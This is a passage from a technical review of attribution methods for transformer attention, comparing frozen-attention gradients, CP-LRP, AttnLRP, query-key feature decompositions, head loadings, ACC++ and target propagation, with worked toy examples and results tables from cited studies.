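The full gradient gives "plot" the correct sign for masking, and freezing gives the wrong one. But the score part depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Lowering all three scores by 2 would leave the model's output unchanged but move the total for "plot" from −0.26 to +0.76. Adding the score part doesn't reliably turn the value part into an estimate of the effect of masking. In a diffuse head, that would require subtracting about $a_j \bar g$ from the value part, and the score part is a different quantity.

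### Holding the heat map fixed

An early and influential use of freezing came in a dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights that do should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained models with a single attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of their experiments, a recurrent network first processed the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contained information about other words.

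One of their measures was the size of the gradient for each word, computed with the attention weights treated as constants in the backward pass. They wanted to know how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed as the heat map showed them. Freezing the weights is the right choice for that question, but it also means that a word gets no credit for attracting attention or for directing attention to another word.

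They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The recurrent network's average correlation was about 0.4 on the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), 0.37 on the longer IMDB reviews, and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. A simpler model, which processed each word separately before the attention layer, had average correlations between 0.48 and 0.84 across the tasks.

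Part of the high agreement in the simpler model comes from how the gradient measure is defined. Jain and Wallace took the gradient with respect to an indicator that equals 1 for the word present, so their measure is the absolute value of gradient times input. With attention frozen and no mixing between words, this is roughly $a_j |g_j|$, so the attention weight is a factor in the measure they compared it with.

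Freezing can't explain the weak correlations in the recurrent models, however. Jain and Wallace also deleted each word in turn and reran the whole model, which recomputes the attention, and the correlations were similar, about 0.33 on SST and 0.30 on IMDB. They acknowledge that many irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's tau, that neither measure is a ground truth, and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

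### Making the credit add up

A later argument for freezing comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in output $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that arrives at that output. The total relevance leaving the layer equals the total entering it, a property called *conservation*. If it holds at every layer, the relevance assigned to the tokens adds up to the output being explained.

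Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input breaks conservation in attention heads. In the notation used here, and without biases, the value route returns $\bar g$, which is the correct total. The key route adds

$$C = \sum_j z_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)$$

and the query route adds the same amount again. $C$ is the attention-weighted covariance between the scores and the weight gradients. In the film-review example it is 0.84, so the total is 2.70 + 0.84 + 0.84, or about 4.37 before rounding, although the head contributed only 2.70. Heads with a large covariance can therefore receive too much or too little of the overall credit.

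To fix this, they freeze the attention weights, which leaves only the value route. They also treat the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, because conservation fails much more severely there. Gradient times input loses almost all its relevance passing back through a normalisation layer, since making the incoming vector slightly longer hardly changes the output. Both changes need only detach these quantities from the gradient computation before applying ordinary gradient times input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

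Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on nine datasets. Starting from a text made only of placeholders, they restored the words in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct answer's probability. Higher is better in this table of four of the datasets:

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Hateful tweets | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.652 |
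| Frozen attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.675 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.750 |

Freezing alone improved the score on six of the nine datasets, lowered it on two and made no difference on one. When normalisation was also treated as constant, freezing helped on all nine, but by at most 0.015. Freezing had a somewhat larger effect in a second test, which removed the words with the smallest absolute relevance first and measured the squared change in the logits. On SST-2, adding frozen attention to constant normalisation reduced that change from 1.78 to 1.56. Most of the improvement over gradient times input came from the normalisation rule.

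The test also included Chefer and colleagues' later heat maps, which scored 0.872 on IMDB and 0.821 on SST-2, well below the full CP-LRP method. Both methods use $a_j g_j$ within a head, but CP-LRP also propagates credit through the value matrices and the rest of the network, and keeps the negative part.

Conservation is a weaker reason to prefer an attribution method than it sounds, because a method that attributed the whole output to the first word of every text would satisfy it perfectly.

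### Sending half the relevance through the weights

Achtibat and colleagues object that freezing gives queries and keys no relevance, which they say makes explanations less faithful and makes it impossible to explain what happens inside those components. Their method, AttnLRP, keeps the constant normalisation but splits relevance equally between any two quantities the network multiplies.

At the product of weights and values, each side receives half, so the weight of token $j$ gets $\tfrac12 a_j g_j$. The softmax rule, which is gradient times input in another form, then gives the score

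$$\tfrac12\, z_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)$$

This is half of score-times-gradient. The score is itself a product of query and key, so each of those gets half of this amount. In a single head without biases, a token that doesn't supply the query ends up with

$$\tfrac12\, a_j g_j + \tfrac14\, z_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)$$

"Plot" therefore gets 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01, "dragged" gets 1.55, and the position that supplies the query gets 0.21. These add up to 1.77 of the original 2.70, and the other 0.93 is lost at the softmax.

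Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. When all $N$ scores are zero, the softmax still gives every token a weight of $1/N$, so they argue that part of its output comes from a built-in constant rather than its inputs, and that this constant should absorb part of the relevance, as a bias does in a linear layer. This explains why relevance need not be strictly conserved, but not how much of it should be lost. Setting every score to 5 also gives weights of $1/N$, and zero has no special status among attention scores.

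Earlier versions of LRP forced conservation at the softmax, either by passing each weight's relevance unchanged to its score or by spreading the constant's share evenly over the scores. A score close to zero could then receive substantial relevance, and the next backward step divides by that score. On one question about a passage on Mount Everest, the relevances reached about $10^{15}$, whereas those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids such large values because its softmax rule contains the score as a factor.

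The two stable methods gave different results on the same passage. CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the token that marks the start of the text and highlighted several irrelevant words. AttnLRP highlighted the correct answer most strongly and gave those words zero or negative relevance. Start tokens often serve as attention sinks, and freezing attention produces $a_j g_j$, which contains a scaled copy of the attention map. That may be why the start token stood out, although one example can't establish this.

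In their main comparison, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image regions in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. For question answering, they measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Model and task | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
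|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, IMDB reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | 0.50 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP did better in every comparison, but attention probably accounts for only part of the large gaps. Mixtral sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, which it chooses with another softmax. The sub-networks also multiply signals together, so the two methods differ in much more than how they treat attention. Achtibat and colleagues connect the large gain on Mixtral to these extra nonlinearities. On Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as using only standard attention layers, the gain was 0.03.

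For standard vision transformers, they recommend skipping the softmax in the backward pass when speed matters, because it adds noise and the difference in faithfulness is minimal. Both methods needed a special rule for the linear layers to work well on images. With the rule from the original paper, CP-LRP scored only 2.53 on ImageNet, so the choice of that rule mattered far more than the treatment of attention.

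A more recent criticism applies to both methods. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and that this omission breaks conservation. Freezing attention makes the omission hard to avoid in models with rotary encoding, because position enters through the queries and keys, and freezing stops the backward pass from reaching them.

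### Comparison with removing single tokens

The CP-LRP variant beat AttnLRP when You and colleagues masked single tokens in the short SST reviews, a test known as leave-one-out. It had almost no advantage on the longer IMDB reviews, which they suggest may be because longer texts contain more features that vary together.

They also bypassed the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers, keeping AttnLRP's rules in the rest. Besides the correlation, the table gives the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. Higher is better for both measures.

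| Softmax bypassed in | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| Layers 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| Layers 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| All layers (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, nearly all the improvement in correlation came from the second half of the network. Layer 10 had the largest effect of any layer, raising the correlation to 0.32 by itself. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in middle and late layers, several of which have flatter attention.

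The IMDB results support this less well. Bypassing the last two layers widened the gap but lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The gap is also a coarser measure on IMDB, because it comes from removing blocks of 16 tokens.

The gap on SST was also sensitive to a single layer. Bypassing the softmax in every layer except the first gave the widest gap, 0.98, and the correlation stayed at 0.52. AttnLRP's small advantage over CP-LRP on this test is therefore weak evidence for sending relevance through the softmax in every layer.

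You et al. offer two explanations for the errors. When all scores are equal, the head attends evenly by default, and AttnLRP may spread relevance over tokens whose removal would change little. When the scores are large but similar, attention looks flat even though single inputs may have strong effects, so the slope at that point doesn't capture the effect of removing an input.

The second explanation doesn't fit the calculation for a single head. With 100 equally weighted tokens, the score gradient was within about 1% of the effect of masking one of them. The raw score that AttnLRP multiplies by is a more likely source of error in such a head. Score-times-gradient is about five times the masking effect if all 100 scores are 5, and has the wrong sign if they are all −5, even though the attention weights are the same in both cases. The experiments don't test this possibility, and removing a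 word from BERT also has effects that a single-head calculation doesn't capture.

Comparing CP-LRP with AttnLRP doesn't isolate the softmax, because CP-LRP also avoids AttnLRP's equal split between weights and values. That split can cause errors by itself. You and colleagues trained a small digit classifier that had attention but no softmax, so its queries, keys and values could be multiplied in either order without changing the output. AttnLRP's maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with the effects of removing single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07. GIM changes the softmax step but keeps the equal split, so it avoids only one of the two possible problems.

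The text experiments cover one model architecture and two datasets of film reviews. They also omit the score gradient without the factor $z_j$, which would be the natural candidate for predicting the effect of masking inside a head.

### Finding the subject of a sentence

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compares the methods on a task where grammar determines which word should matter. A model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The correct form depends on the subject, and at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Each method attributes the difference between the two forms' logits to the input tokens. The paper then counts how often the subject is among the two most relevant tokens, using more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences per model.

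| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 |

ALTI-Logit also freezes attention, and it divides the final logit among all the layers' outputs. Both methods that freeze attention beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 and lost to it on Llama 3. In Llama's heat maps, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the token that marks the beginning of the text, much as CP-LRP did in the Everest example. Ordinary gradient times input scored between 0.21 and 0.38, and on GPT-2 small it did slightly worse than chance.

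The researchers could not explain why the order changes between model families. The results for BERT and GPT-2 are the most informative about attention, because those models multiply signals only inside their attention heads. Llama also multiplies signals in its feed-forward layers, so its large gap, like Mixtral's, may have causes other than attention.

The measure also assumes that a model which picks the right verb form relied on the subject. That is reasonable when a misleading noun comes between the subject and the verb, but the model could use other clues, such as an earlier "these" or "each". An attribution method that correctly identified such a clue would score lower.

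On BERT-base, frozen attention did better than AttnLRP when the test was masking words in short film reviews, but AttnLRP did better at finding the subject. The difference between the tasks may explain part of this. To get the verb right, a model has to select one noun and ignore another, and it makes that selection through queries and keys. In a review, many words contribute to the sentiment directly. But GPT-2 had to ignore the same misleading nouns, and the frozen methods did better on that model.

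## How can an attention score itself be explained?

Freezing attention does not explain why a head attends to particular tokens, and a gradient sent back through the softmax measures only how much that attention affected the output. Neither method identifies which parts of the query matched which parts of the keys. The attention score is the natural place to look for this match because it is computed using only multiplication and addition.

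### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and vice versa. So if we write both vectors as sums of parts, the score splits exactly into one term for each pair of parts. The parts are usually *features* found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Many of these directions respond to a recognisable concept, such as "first name".

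Let $x$ be the vector at the position that supplies the query and $x_j$ the vector at token $j$, and write

$$x = \sum_m f_m r_m + b + e, \qquad x_j = \sum_n f_{jn} r_n + b + e_j$$

Here $r_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_m$ and $f_{jm}$ are its activations at the two positions, $b$ is the autoencoder's constant bias, and $e$ and $e_j$ are the errors it leaves. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt d$, the score is $x^\top W x_j$, and multiplying out gives

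$$z_j = \sum_m \sum_n f_m f_{jn}\, r_m^\top W r_n + \sum_m f_m\, r_m^\top W (b + e_j) + \sum_n f_{jn}\, (b + e)^\top W r_n + (b + e)^\top W (b + e_j)$$

The double sum pairs features with features, and the other terms involve a bias or an error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion without the errors. It separates the activations, which depend on the text, from the strength of each pairing, $r_m^\top W r_n$, which depends only on the model's weights.

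The terms add up to the score for any choice of parts, even random directions, so an exact sum is no evidence that the parts are meaningful. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for example, splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents and displays the score from any chosen set of subcomponent pairs. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), two such components contribute strongly when a head attends from "John" to "went". The query-side component responds to names, and the key-side component responds to a token that follows a name. Removing them suppresses the attention pattern, which is better evidence than an exact sum that the components are meaningful.

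The number of terms can be a problem, since 100 active features on each side give 10,000 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that attention may depend on the balance of many positive and negative terms. More encouragingly, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) finds that the pairing strengths are quite sparse. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), a few shared directions of the query-key space are enough to capture some interpretable matches, such as a word's semantic category.

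### Adding the missing step to attribution graphs

The nodes of an attribution graph are features, and each edge measures how much one feature influenced another in a later layer. Freezing attention makes these influences linear, so they add up. But when an edge runs between two tokens, the graph doesn't show which heads carried the influence or why those heads attended from one token to the other. According to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts. The paper adds both missing facts to the graphs.

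For the first, they compute *head loadings*. If feature $s$ at one token feeds feature $t$ at a later one, head $h$ contributes

$$f_s f_t \left( r_t^\top O_h V_h r_s \right) a^h$$

to the edge, where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $a^h$ is the attention weight that the later position gives the earlier one. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and the skip connection. The weight is still a constant here. Its explanation comes from the second piece, the *query-key attribution*, which lists the pairwise terms of that head's score in order of size.

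The loadings would be hard to compute if many layers separated the two features, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder at every layer, so that an edge crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an attribution may hold only for the prompt on which it was computed.

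One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The old graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which showed that the model had copied the name but not how the model had found it. The head loadings identified a small set of heads. The main terms in those heads' attention scores came from two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

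The token "Sally" carried the second kind of information because earlier heads had moved it there. In those heads, a "first name" feature on the query side matched a "title preceding a name" feature on "Aunt".

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" only where these heads compute their scores. They left the value vectors unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the name. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to the name when the first ones stop.

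Head loadings matter most when the features alone look similar. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that determine the answer draw on similar features at "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour is correct, and another set does so when it is wrong. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the score in the first set and lowers it in the second. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from yes to no.

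Query-key attributions can also explain attention that makes no sense from the words alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The head seems to detect mismatched places. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, which is well above the value for Zambia but far below the original, so the mismatch explains only part of the original weight.

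A different approach replaces the attention layers with a model that is easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a replacement, whose small units give cleaner versions of known head behaviours. The same research group has built circuit graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, and these are available online through Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

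### Why a large term can have no effect

The main limit of Kamath and colleagues' method, which they acknowledge, is that it explains a score, while the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The method produces terms for those tokens, including negative ones, but someone has to inspect them by hand to find which ones lowered a competing token's score.

The earlier prompt says that Ann has a cat and Ben has a dog, and then asks what Ben has. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt can attend only to "cat", "dog" and "has", and that each attention score has three terms.

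| Term (query side × key side) | "cat" | "dog" | "has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All query features × key-side bias | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "Expects a pet" × "animal" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Asks about Ben" × "belongs to Ben" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Attention weight | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 |

Ranking the terms in the score for "dog" by size reverses their order of importance for the attention weight. The bias term is the largest, but removing it lowers all three scores by 4 and leaves the weights unchanged. Removing the second-largest term lowers the weight on "dog" to 0.79, and removing the third-largest lowers it to 0.49.

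Every expansion of an attention score into query-side and key-side parts produces some terms that are the same for all key tokens, and the softmax cancels these. Leaving aside normalisation and rotary encoding, this includes any term whose key-side part is the constant $b$. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* splits the query and the key each into a mean and a deviation from it, which gives four terms. The two with the mean key cannot affect the weights. The term that pairs the mean query with the key's deviation can, and it shows which tokens the head favours whatever the query is.

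Competition can also work through negative terms. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes cases in which such terms lower the score of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question until the head attends more to a wrong answer. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B, which anyone studying one pair of tokens at a time would miss.

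They also give an example of a rule that the terms did not reveal. Their model splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The query-key attributions matched features for the two parts, which suggested that the head would do this for any year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

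### Explaining a score by contrast

The simplest repair is to explain a difference between two scores. The normalising sum $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two weights, so

$$z_j - z_k = \ln \frac{a_j}{a_k}$$

exactly. Subtracting the terms for "cat" from those for "dog" leaves 0, 0 and 2, so the head preferred "dog" to "cat" only because of the match with Ben. Compared with "has", the differences are 0, 3 and 2, and the animal term becomes the largest. The explanation depends on which competitor one has in mind.

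To compare a token with all competitors at once, let $c_{ij}$ be the contribution of term $i$ to the score of token $j$, so that $z_j = \sum_i c_{ij}$. Now strengthen term $i$ slightly by multiplying it by $1 + \varepsilon$ in every score. Since $\ln a_j = z_j - \ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ rises by the attention-weighted average of the changes in score, the logarithm of the weight rises by

$$\varepsilon \left( c_{ij} - \sum_k a_k c_{ik} \right)$$

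to first order. The bracket is the term's contrastive contribution, and it is zero for a term that is equal for all tokens. Added up over all terms, these contributions give the score minus the weighted mean score:

$$z_j - \sum_k a_k z_k = \ln a_j - \sum_k a_k \ln a_k$$

The last sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the head's attention, which is the same for every token in the row. The contrastive terms therefore add up to the logarithm of the token's weight plus this entropy. For "dog", the terms are 0, 0.02 and 0.25, which are in the right order, and their total is −0.13 + 0.40 = 0.27.

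These values are small because "dog" has most of the attention and so makes up most of the average it is compared with. Leaving it out of the average divides all the values by $1 - a_j$, here 0.124. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) developed an earlier method, ACC, which looks for the features that cause a head to attend to a token. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they describe the quantity ACC uses, "relative attention", as how much a head prefers one token to the average of every other token.

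If that average counts all the others equally, the animal term for "dog" gets 1.5 and the Ben term gets 2. The animal term looks almost as important as the Ben term because "has" counts as much as "cat", although "has" received hardly any attention. Most tokens in a long text receive similarly little attention.

### Following one attention weight through the softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, from February 2026, replaces relative attention with the real softmax. Its method, ACC++, uses integrated gradients to explain a single attention weight. It multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that goes from 0 to 1. At $t = 0$ all the scores are zero and attention is even, and at $t = 1$ the scores have their actual values. With $a_k(t)$ for the weights along the way, part $i$ gets the following credit for the weight of token $s$:

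$$\int_0^1 a_s(t) \left( c_{is} - \sum_k a_k(t)\, c_{ik} \right) dt$$

The bracket is the contrastive contribution again, now averaged over the whole path from even attention to the actual pattern. The credits add up to the token's weight minus the weight it would have under even attention. They also don't depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Applied to the weight on "dog", the formula gives:

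| Term | Size in the score | Contrastive contribution | Integrated gradients | Weight lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-side bias | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Expects a pet" × "animal" | 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| "Asks about Ben" × "belongs to Ben" | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 9 | 0.27 | 0.54 | |

This method splits the output of each earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, along the singular vectors of the query-key matrix of the head being explained, instead of using pairs of autoencoder features. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate "signal". The method ranks the candidates with the formula, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold of between 1.5 and 2.5 times its value under even attention. In the example, removing the Ben term is enough, so that term alone is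 the explanation.

Removing signals cumulatively also handles duplicates. If either of two signals would be enough to hold the head's attention, the procedure has to remove both. But the ranking stays fixed, so it can become outdated as removals change the head's attention.

The method traces a whole circuit by starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and working backward, repeating the search for every attention weight it reaches. This takes one forward pass and no second prompt. Rotary encoding ordinarily requires a different query-key matrix for every distance between tokens, but the paper proves that moving the rotation and any biases into the token vectors lets each head keep a single matrix. The proof requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, which they did in the models tested.

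The circuits are much smaller than those of the earlier method. These are the averages for the task in which the model must answer "Mary" after "John gave a drink to":

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The smaller circuits agree with published circuits about as well as the larger ones did. ACC++ defines its candidates more narrowly than ACC, so the softmax formula may not be the only cause of the reduction. In a separate test, removing the selected signals changed task performance considerably more than removing random ones, although the vectors at each position barely changed.

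A language model then wrote a short description of each signal based on texts that activated it, and a second step tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell such texts from random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test can rule out descriptions that don't help identify activating texts, but a description can pass and still be vague.

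In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on which of the two people the prompt mentioned first, while in Pythia-160M they varied with the prompt's surface wording. One of GPT-2's heads copies the correct name in both groups but uses different signals to locate it. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head attends to the name based on that mark. The head relies on more general signs of parallel structure when the correct name comes first.

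In a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by sentence form and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike ($r = 0.88$ with genetic distance between languages), though this correlation is based on only six language pairs.

One head can do the same job in response to different signals, which bears on a dispute about multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks an answer with heads that match a "correct answer" feature on the options, especially when the query has a feature for being about to answer such a question. A LessWrong forum post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, objects that this cannot work when the question comes after the options. A token can't draw on later text, so nothing at the options could yet mark one as correct.

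The post compares both orders in three Llama 3 models, testing each model on a set of questions that it answered with at least 90% accuracy in either order. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders, which the post takes as evidence of a shared mechanism that doesn't use the feature. The argument about order is sound, but the evidence from heads is weaker because, as the post acknowledges, the same heads could be matching different features in each order. Decomposing the heads' scores in both orders would directly test whether they do.

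ACC++ has its own limitations. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. It explains why a head attended to a token, but doesn't measure whether that attention helped the answer.

### Tracing the answer back to queries and keys

The target-propagation method of Jantsch and colleagues, from March 2026, starts from the answer instead and sends each token's score gradient on to the queries and keys. Within one head, term $i$ of the scores receives

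$$\sum_j c_{ij}\, a_j (g_j - \bar g)$$

before the method weights its different paths. Suppose the output is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat", with weight gradients of 1 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 0 for "has". The bias term then gets zero, the animal term 0.01 and the Ben term 0.43. The animal term gets almost nothing because it draws attention to "cat" as well as "dog". Removing each term would lower the output by 0, 0.08 and 0.76, so the order is right but the sizes are too small, as one would expect from a local gradient in a head that already favours one token.

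Jantsch and colleagues give half the total weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens in one test and those of all other tokens in a second. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer in the second test minus that in the first, in percentage points, so higher is better.

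| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers and heads | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Target propagation performed best on all three tasks, but plain average attention was nearly as good on reading comprehension, where a short passage contains the answer. The lead was largest on film reviews, where many words contribute. Target propagation also treats the gates inside the MLPs differently from an ordinary gradient, so the results don't isolate the effect of the centred score gradients.

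Varying the weight on each path gives a better idea of what the query and key paths contribute. The method ranked words best with 50–70% of the weight on the paths that carry content, which are the value path in attention and its counterpart in the MLPs. It ranked heads and neurons best with about 20% on those paths and 80% on the paths that control what passes through. This fits the idea that freezing attention does less harm to finding important words than to finding the components that selected them. The control paths again include the MLP gates, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from attention.

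Zeroing can give a model unusual inputs, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared their ranking of all 1,024 heads with activation patching on 200 prompts of the two-names task. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Among heads with a real effect, the two methods always gave the same sign. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which the researchers attributed to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order was mostly noise. On the reading task, their method took 129 seconds, while patching took about an hour and a half.

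Because the method explains a logit, it misses heads that help only by suppressing other answers. It also has the same weakness as score gradients in saturated heads.
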